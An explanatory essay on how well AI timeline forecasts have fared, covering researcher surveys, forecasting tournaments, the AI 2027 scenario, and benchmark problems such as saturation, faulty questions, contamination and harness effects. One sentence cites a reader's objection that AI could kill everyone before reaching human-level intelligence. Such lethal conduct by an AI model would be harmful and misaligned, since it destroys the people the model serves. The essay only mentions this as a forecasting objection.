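Some critics think better wording can't fix questions about AGI, because AI doesn't become general at a single moment. AI systems can be far better than people at one thing and far worse at another. The 2023 survey respondents expected this unevenness to last. Of 39 specific tasks, they gave 33 at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years, but they expected it to be 17 years before AI could wire a new house and 22 before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems. If abilities arrive this far apart, "AGI by 2035" is a vague forecast unless the forecaster names the abilities. The Cybernews poll that Playtech describes defined AGI as a system that can do "a broad range" of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Respondents had to decide for themselves how broad that was, which may partly explain why some said AGI already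 existed while others expected it years from now.

One reply is that "every task" remains well defined however uneven AI's abilities are, because HLMI arrives when AI meets the standard on the last task. But the date then depends entirely on the hardest task. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls this a very high bar and notes that it includes physical as well as intellectual tasks. AI that did 95% of all paid work would have transformed the economy without meeting the definition. A reader of AI Impacts' summary of the 2023 results similarly objected that AI could kill everyone before reaching either HLMI or FAOL, so neither date is much of a guide to when AI becomes dangerous.

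Mertens and colleagues looked for "crashing waves", in which AI abruptly masters a narrow set of tasks, and found little evidence of them. Instead, performance on text-based work rose gradually across many tasks at once. This weakens the case that AI's abilities are wildly uneven, at least for tasks that language models can attempt. But a gradual rise still has no obvious threshold at which to announce AGI.

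Forecasters can avoid the problem by choosing a target that is easier to check. One question in the tournament run by Karger and colleagues was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters gave this a 1% chance of happening by 2030. A referee can settle such a question easily, but the answer depends on Bostrom's standards and on whether he makes a statement at all. The Forecasting Research Institute's question about eight-hour software tasks relies on measurements instead, but it covers only software.

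### What a repeated question can reveal

Defenders of the surveys argue that changes in the answers over time can be informative even if the dates are unreliable. A thermometer that always reads five degrees too high still shows whether a room is getting warmer. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions that year were identical to those of 2016 and 2022. Sarma and colleagues consider repeating questions a strength because it can show how experts react to events such as the release of the language model GPT-3.

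The argument works only if the distortion stays the same from one survey to the next. One way to test this is to compare forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL), which should move together.

| Survey | HLMI, 50% year | Years away | FAOL, 50% year | Years away | FAOL wait ÷ HLMI wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 | 2.7 |
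| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 | 4.1 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier, while the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 28 years later. Anyone who saw the answers to only one of the two questions would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. Because the forecasts moved in opposite directions, the surveys don't clearly show how researchers reacted to the release of GPT-3 in 2020, the event that Sarma and colleagues mention.

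The defence holds up much better after 2022. The distortion is still not a fixed number of years, since the gap between the forecast dates for HLMI and FAOL shrank from 104 years to 56 between 2022 and 2024. But the expected waits fell by similar proportions, 53% for HLMI and 48% for FAOL, so both questions show a similar relative change in expectations.

Other checks suggest that the change was real. The 2023 team invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, but those from the original two had very similar opinions to the rest. Answers in the fixed-years format, the later of the two, put HLMI at 2057 in 2023, still earlier than the combined date of 2060 in 2022. But the answers about specific tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average change was one year. Most of these dates were already less than a decade away, so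 they had less room to move.

The HLMI question uses 40 years as its last fixed point, while other questions use 50, because the team kept an error from an early survey so that the results would remain comparable. Respondents' preference for round numbers can also exaggerate a change between surveys. Between 2023 and 2024, the median answer to the general extinction question doubled from 5% to 10%, but the average rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

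The surveys since 2022 are good evidence that researchers came to expect advanced AI much sooner, but not that they were right to do so. Nearly all the researchers had watched the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, and people who change their minds for the same reason can all overreact or all underreact.

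## How past AI forecasts turned out

People have been predicting dates for human-level AI since 1950, so there are many old forecasts to check. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) studied 257 AI predictions that two researchers at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) had collected from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

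### Predictions since 1950

Few of the predictors had named a year by which they thought AI had a 50% chance of arriving, so Armstrong reduced each statement to a single date. He used the midpoint of a range and the median answer of a survey. If someone gave a date only for a weaker or stronger kind of AI, such as superintelligence, he used that date. He had to judge from context whether a phrase like "within thirty years" meant a range or a deadline.

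The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. Of the 95 predictions, 34 were for 16 to 25 years ahead, the most popular range. A cynical explanation is that twenty years is close enough to make a forecaster's work seem important, but far enough away that they will have retired before anyone can check. The fifteen predictions that had failed by 2012 clustered at about the same distance. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that newer predictions might well share the errors of the old ones.

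The cluster of predictions about twenty years away is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it looks. Human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so the collection could contain failed predictions but no successful ones. If human-level AI arrives in 2035, everyone who said "twenty years" in 2015 will have been right. AI Impacts accepts weak evidence that forecasters prefer dates about twenty years away, but sees little evidence that a bias causes this.

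Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau law, the suspected tendency of people to predict that AI will arrive just before their own death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 gave a date within five years of it. An earlier count in Armstrong's *AI timeline predictions* found six of 37. In the comments on that piece, Sotala used each person's earliest prediction and assumed that everyone lives to 80. By his count, 19 people expected AI in their lifetime and 27 didn't.

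Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions look just like other people's, came from a spreadsheet mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* notes that their data had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column showing whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", so the inventor Ray Kurzweil appeared as both an expert and a non-expert. Both accepted the correction. When Armstrong regrouped the data, 54% of predictions by AGI researchers were for dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. People working directly on AGI therefore give earlier dates, although the numbers are small and don't show which group is more accurate.

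The collection is also incomplete. It includes only the statements the researchers could find, and it leaves out people who called AI impossible because they gave no date to plot.

Some individual failures are famous. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Armstrong and Sotala recount that J. Storrs Hall wrote in 2011 that AIs would be replacing scientists and others in thinking professions within a decade. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. Hospitals still employ many radiologists. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Even that narrower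 claim didn't support his advice to stop training radiologists, because they do more than read scans.

People remember failed bold forecasts better than failed cautious ones, so these examples may be unrepresentative. According to AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions*, past forecasts look fairly similar to recent ones, apart from a few very early optimistic predictions.

### Milestones from the 2016 survey

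Shorter-range forecasts are easier to score. In 2016 the AI Impacts survey asked 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a high-school essay. Scott Alexander's 2023 blog post *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the median forecasts with what had happened. Six were too early and six too late, which suggests no consistent bias. The only severe miss was on the video game Angry Birds, where researchers had been 90% sure that AI would have beaten the best human players by then.

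Levermore (2023) scored the same survey separately. He judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones, against about nine that the researchers had expected, and gave their median forecasts a Brier score of 0.21. Multiplying every predicted wait by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.27, and dividing every wait by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29, so the researchers had judged the overall pace well.

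The researchers were less good at predicting which milestones would come first. Someone who knew only that AI would reach 10 of the 32 milestones, and so gave each a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21. Levermore's method is somewhat unfair to the researchers, since he usually rounded their probabilities down to the nearest one they had stated. Their ordering was still better than random, because shuffling the forecasts among the milestones worsened the score to 0.31.

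These scores also depend on the judge. The forum version of the post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, notes that Levermore changed his mind about two milestones, which moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21. He also disagreed with Alexander, who thought AI could already write a high-school essay that would get high marks.

The finding of no consistent bias may not last, because Alexander's table had 15 milestones that AI had not reached and whose forecast dates were still in the future. A forecast proves too late if AI reaches the milestone before the forecast date, which can happen at any time, but it can't prove too early until that date has passed. Eleven of the 15 had dates from 2024 to 2026, so they could soon prove too early or too late. The other four had dates from 2036 to 2066, so before 2036 they could prove too late but not too early.

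One of those four may already have done so. The researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 2066. In November 2026 the blogger Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. If the proof stands, the forecast was about 40 years too late, though on a strict reading the proof might not count because a person helped.

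When AI Impacts asked the same questions in 2022, the answers were much less accurate. Alexander counted nine milestones that AI reached earlier than the median forecast and none that it reached later. The program Pluribus had beaten champion poker players in 2019, yet the 2022 respondents did not expect AI to be able to win the World Series of Poker until 2027. ChatGPT met five more milestones about three months after the survey closed, although respondents had expected them to take four to ten years.

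Alexander suggests that respondents judge how hard a task sounds and choose a number of years to match. Suppose researchers say "six years" in both 2016 and 2022, and AI first does the task in 2023. The 2016 forecast is off by one year and the 2022 forecast by five, although the method was the same. This seems to be part of the explanation, since the median forecast date moved three years later in the six years between the surveys. Some of the success in 2016 was therefore probably luck.

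The expected wait for an AI milestone can grow over time. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that when researchers from the 2016 survey answered again in 2019, the year by which their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2062 to 2076. Their expected wait grew from 46 years to 57.

### The persuasion tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and earned rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. They stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, a month before ChatGPT launched.

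By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute published a report on them, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The institute's summary of the report, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to AI achievements that later happened.

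| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. Their 2.3% forecast for the Olympiad result gets a Brier score of 0.95, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

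The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and domain experts expected $3.50, but the price was $7.50. Companies removed 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate.

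Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still showed no advantage over extending the trend.

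The institute also hoped to learn whose views on long-term danger deserve more trust. It compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. People who thought catastrophe likely were about as accurate as people who thought it unlikely. A few dozen questions give only a noisy measure of forecasting skill, so the comparison could have missed a weak relationship. The next set of questions resolves in 2030.

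### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's LEAP panel answers new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes the first three rounds, which began in June 2025 with 339 experts. For most numerical questions, panelists give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentile forecasts, so the institute can see who was surprised and by how much. They also explain their reasoning. About half of the variation in forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

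The median expert surveyed in late 2025 predicted that the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader commented that the test set had only 15 problems, so the forecast for 2026 was too low by about three problems (five solved, rather than about two).

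The panel may also have been too cautious about mathematics. Its median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that include the Riemann hypothesis. If the proof Zvi reports is correct, the median forecast would get a respectable Brier score of 0.16. The most sceptical quarter of experts, who gave less than 30%, would score 0.49 or worse.

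Forecasters can expect AI to score well on a benchmark without thinking that the score means much. In the panel's fifth wave, published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected that by 2028 AI would beat the superforecaster baseline on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill. The forecasting company Good Judgment, which employs superforecasters, objected when the institute called the superforecasters "bullish". Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes a superforecaster who noted that, if enough AI systems took the test, one would eventually beat the baseline by chance.

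The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, updated the panel's AGI forecasts. AGI was defined as a system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

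The 2050 date is conditional, so it implies that experts see about a 40% chance of AGI by then (half of 80%), not 50%. The overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because they combine two separate medians.

Panelists had also raised their estimates of AI's importance since the first wave. On a ten-level scale of technological impact, the average forecast for 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

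### Forecasts that ran too fast

Company leaders, by contrast, have often forecast advances too early. *2025 in AI predictions*, a list of dated claims with verdicts, rates Musk's forecast of smarter-than-human AI by the end of 2025 "mostly false", while noting that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. It also includes Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025, which none did. If Zvi's report is right, an AI from another company helped to solve one the following year, which would make McLau's forecast closer on timing than many cautious ones.

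Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at about 6% under its own definition, and gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all. Many company forecasts are too vague to score.

The most detailed forecast of fast AI progress is AI 2027, a scenario written by people outside the big AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, had published a forecast in 2021 covering the years to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that he got nearly all of it right. He did expect American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024, when they came in late 2022, and he expected a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen. The praise comes from another co-author of AI 2027. If enough people publish forecasts, some will do very well by luck, and people pay more attention to forecasters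 who have had a success.

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described month by month how AI might become superhuman. At the time, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. AI could therefore progress more slowly than in the scenario without contradicting their median forecasts.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (early 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what had happened, and estimated that progress was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. A note from July 2026 raised this to about 75%. At a constant 65% pace, something the scenario places at the end of 2027, 33 months after publication, would take 51 months and arrive in mid-2029. At 75%, it would arrive around the end of 2028.

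A single percentage hides large differences between the items. One author explained in a reply at Second Thoughts that a combined score of 80% averaged AI companies' revenue with their market value. Revenue was ahead of the scenario. Graders can also disagree about a simple benchmark. The scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. *Checking in on AI-2027* called the 82% that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached by late September "remarkably close". But the forecast looked only a few months ahead, and by Epoch AI's count the best score was still only 80.9% at the end of the year.

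In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that part of the scenario had predicted slower progress than was happening. METR had estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI itself caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that, if METR is right, AI's contribution to the speed of research is five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect that in 2027 there will be an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than stop using it. Even the one who had expected this soonest previously gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

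Outsiders can't check the main evidence for this change. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data from their report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). By contrast, Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real work tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* predicted. Both findings could be true, since research could speed up at one company while AI improves slowly on messy tasks at another, so nobody can simply call the scenario ahead of schedule or behind it.

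### Five benchmarks are not five tests

The forecasts with the best recent record are the pooled predictions that 421 people made at the start of 2025 about what AI would achieve by the end of the year. Epoch AI's analysis compares their median predictions with the results.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 88% | 80.9% |
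| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasters were mostly young AI professionals, and half expected HLMI by 2030. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says their accuracy would "naively" suggest HLMI is on track for 2030. But forecasters who gave later dates for HLMI predicted the benchmarks about as well as those who gave earlier ones. The results therefore can't show which group is right about HLMI, since two people can expect the same test scores and disagree about how much those scores matter.

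Five good forecasts also provide less evidence than they seem to. Epoch AI notes that scores on these benchmarks are strongly correlated, perhaps because they all depend on one general level of capability. If each pair of results has a correlation *r*, a standard formula for how many independent tests *n* questions are worth is

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If forecast errors on five benchmarks had a correlation of 0.8 with one another, a figure chosen only for illustration, the five would provide about as much evidence of forecasting skill as 1.2 independent benchmarks. Someone who correctly guessed how much AI would improve in 2025 would have done well on all five, and a wrong guess could have made all five forecasts inaccurate.

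Several failed forecasts can stem from the same error. If the four AI results in the persuasion tournament had been independent, superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If a single cause drove them all, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. The superforecasters may have made one large mistake, underestimating how quickly language models would improve. Similarly, a single product, ChatGPT, reached five milestones soon after the 2022 survey.

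Questions about AI's effects provide more independent checks, because the answers depend on customers and voters as well as on the models. The 2025 forecasters did worse on these questions, underestimating revenue and overestimating public concern. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but it was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but even tripling the correct one would have produced only $19.2 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

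## What benchmark scores measure, and how they go wrong

Forecasts of benchmark scores are easy to settle because developers and independent testers publish dated results that a referee can look up. For example, traders in Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* bet on the highest accuracy reported by the end of 2026 on a set of research-level mathematics problems. At one point they put the chance of a score of 90% or more at 4%. In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6%.

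Even this market requires some judgement, because its rules allow an updated version of the test only if it is of comparable difficulty. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, replaced the test in June 2026 after finding errors in many of the problems, so someone has to decide whether the corrected version is about as hard as the old one.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems all score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, became saturated in about three years. Sarma and colleagues recount that GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Many leading models have since scored in the high 80s, close to the roughly 90% that human experts achieve.

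Epoch AI and more than 60 mathematicians built FrontierMath to last longer. They wrote original problems and kept nearly all of them unpublished. At launch in November 2024, the leading models solved fewer than 2%. The mathematician Terence Tao thought the hardest problems might hold out for several years. In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, fifty problems written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each author spent a few weeks on a small research project and turned the result into a question with a checkable answer. Epoch AI wrote that AI might not solve some of these problems for decades. Fourteen months later, AI had solved every problem still in the set, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位).

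The first and last scores below come from that report. The others come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

| System | Tier 4 score | Version of the test |
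|---|---|---|
| Best at launch (July 2025) | about 5% | original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | original |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | original |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | original |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 88% | corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 97.6% | corrected |

The corrected version has 43 problems. Two are public and don't count towards the score, so Astra's 97.6% means 40 out of 41. The Decoder reported 88% for Claude Fable 5, or 36 out of 41, while 量子位 gives the same model 90.2%, or 37. One lucky or unlucky attempt changes the score by more than two percentage points, and no future model can beat Astra by more than one problem.

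Epoch AI called Tier 4 saturated because each problem had been solved at least once by some AI. Counting any success over many attempts gives a higher figure than an ordinary score. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* used this method in October 2025. GPT-5 solved 46% of the problems at least once in 32 runs, and all the models together had solved 57%. The title's estimate may well have been right about the models of the time. By June 2026, though, Fable 5 had scored 87% on the three easier tiers of the corrected test, so what current models can solve with more attempts is a poor guide to what next year's models will solve.

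When a test saturates, forecasters need a harder one, and scores start again near zero. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests AI systems on 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a program that checks proofs, on a budget of $300 per problem. Astra scored 3%, or two problems, in the same month that it scored 97.6% on another mathematics test from the same organisation. The score on either test depends as much on the choice of problems as on the model.

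Harder tests may also be less convenient for forecasters. Epoch AI's *AI in math* summarises an argument by Greg Burnham that new reasoning benchmarks must lack at least one of four features: a text-only format, short tasks, easy grading, and tasks that human experts do better than AI. A benchmark that is hard to grade would be much less appealing as a forecasting target.

### Faulty questions

FrontierMath's problems passed expert review before they entered the test, yet many had errors. 量子位 reports that OpenAI found more errors than expected while testing its models. Epoch AI then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspicious problems and had mathematicians check them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, this review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems by May 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that, in the end, the team corrected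 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total. In Tier 4 alone, it corrected 12 of the original 50 and removed seven.

Some errors lower scores unfairly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a grading fault that marked correct answers from several versions of GPT-5.2 as wrong. One of the public sample problems didn't match the intended question, and several models got no credit for correctly solving it as written.

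These repairs make the rise from 38% to 88% hard to interpret. If all 19 faulty Tier 4 problems had wrong answer keys, a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 62% on the original version. The actual maximum was probably higher, because some errors may not have changed the answer. Still, part of the increase came from fixing the test and part from better models, and the only way to separate the two effects is to run the same models on both versions.

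Tests of programming and computer use also contain mistakes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) cites reviews of SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld as evidence that some benchmarks have high error rates. Because errors limit the highest possible score, a plateau at 85% could mean either that AI has stopped improving or that the remaining questions are broken.

Reports about benchmarks can also confuse readers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that performance on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 60% to close to 100% during 2025, but these figures are percentages of a human baseline. Raw scores in the same publication are lower, at about 76% for GPT-5.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in late 2025. Stanford HAI also reports that between 2% and 42% of the questions on nine popular benchmarks are invalid. But the chart labels these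 figures "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that experts confirmed as faulty. If it means that here, the error rate across a whole test could be much lower than 42%.

### Contamination and Goodhart's law

Contamination occurs when test questions or answers end up in a model's training data. The model can then score well by remembering, like a student who has already seen the exam. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options on MMLU 57% of the time. Someone who knows the subject can often pick the right answer, but would have trouble reproducing the examiners' exact wrong answers.

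A score can mislead even if no question has leaked. Goodhart's law is the observation that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. AI companies compete on well-known benchmarks, so they have reason to train models on similar tasks and to publish the version that scores best. In 2025 Meta submitted a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversational style, to LM Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote between two AI answers. That version differed substantially from the one the public received. Critics also suspected Meta of training on test data, which the company disputed.

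OpenAI's role in FrontierMath raised both worries. The company funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI did not tell the contributing mathematicians this, and Sarma and colleagues report that the arrangement became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 results. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in the first three tiers of the original test and solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the remaining problems and solutions.

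The withheld material allows a check for contamination. On the first three tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. But with only 53 withheld solutions in the first three tiers, rough arithmetic suggests that the check would usually miss an unfair advantage of less than about 15 percentage points there.

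Claude Fable 5 provides better evidence. Anthropic didn't have OpenAI's exclusive access, yet its model solved about nine in ten of the corrected Tier 4 problems, so leaked answers can't be the main reason scores have risen across the industry. Goodhart's law could still apply, because every company could be training on problems in a similar style.

### The software around the model

A harness is the software around a model during a test. It sets the model's tools, memory and number of attempts. The clearest example of its influence on scores is ARC-AGI-3. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, describes this benchmark as a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals an AI system has to work out by exploring, without instructions.

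ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 test, tried Astra with two harnesses. On 3 September 2026, its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work. Testing with the Provider Adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

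The memory features mattered more than extra reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of one game, but Sol solved all six levels when OpenAI's own harness kept its reasoning and condensed the conversation.

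On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, about an eightfold improvement. Many news reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness, and so implied a thirteenfold improvement. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made this mistake.

Using the same harness for every company makes comparisons between them fairer, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* notes that rival developers can't use OpenAI's adapter. But a customer who buys access to a model may get its memory features too, so a test without them can understate what the product does. Forecasters should say which harness they mean, because a prediction that the best ARC-AGI-3 score would pass 80% by the end of September 2026 would have been right under only one of them.

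Other settings have smaller effects. In November 2025 Epoch AI gave models ten times as much text to work with on each FrontierMath problem, because they were running out more often. It reran only some of the strongest models, so older and newer scores aren't fully comparable. Technical faults can also lower scores. Gemini 3 Pro scored 19% on Tier 4, but Epoch AI had marked three of the 48 problems wrong because of repeated connection errors. The model would have scored 25% if it had solved all three.

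### What a high score means

A test can be new, free of errors and fairly run, and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a test measures what its designers say it measures. François Chollet designed the original ARC-AGI test to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new kinds of problem without relying on memorised patterns. Sarma and colleagues think it is unclear whether rising scores on its successor, ARC-AGI-2, reflect better abstract reasoning or methods suited to that test's structure.

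People disagreed about ARC-AGI-3 in the same way. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said people might look back on this model as the point when AGI was created. According to Live Science, ARC Prize replied that saturating its benchmark doesn't prove AGI, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules, unlike the open-ended real world.

Watching how a model reaches its answers can help settle such arguments, because a correct final answer alone may not show whether the model took a shortcut. ARC Prize observed Astra turning unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and inventing a shorthand to keep track of them. Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. These observations make it more likely that Astra really learned the games. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last unsolved Tier 4 problem, told reporters that earlier AI systems had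 looked for numerical shortcuts but that Astra's solution was close to his own.

Tests designed for people can be especially misleading when given to AI, because abilities that usually go together in humans may not go together in AI. Anyone who wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad can presumably read an analogue clock. AI has reached gold-medal standard, but Stanford HAI reports that the best model on a clock-reading test was right only 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people.

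### Costa's audit

These failures have a common structure, which Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, sets out as an equation:

*Y*(*m*, *b*, *v*, *p*, *r*, *j*, *t*) = *h*(*θ*; *p*, *r*, *j*) + *ε*

*Y* is the score of model *m* on version *v* of benchmark *b* at date *t*. The function *h*, whose form depends on the benchmark and its version, produces this score from the model's underlying ability *θ*, the protocol *p* (including the prompt and harness), the resource budget *r*, the judge or grading method *j*, and random error *ε*. Costa uses the equation as a checklist of things other than ability that can change a score, and doesn't try to estimate it.

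The cases above fit it well. Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores differ because of *p*. Epoch AI's larger allowance on FrontierMath changed *r*, its repaired grader changed *j*, and its corrected problem set changed *v*. A forecaster who fits a trend line to published scores assumes that these effects are small or cancel out.

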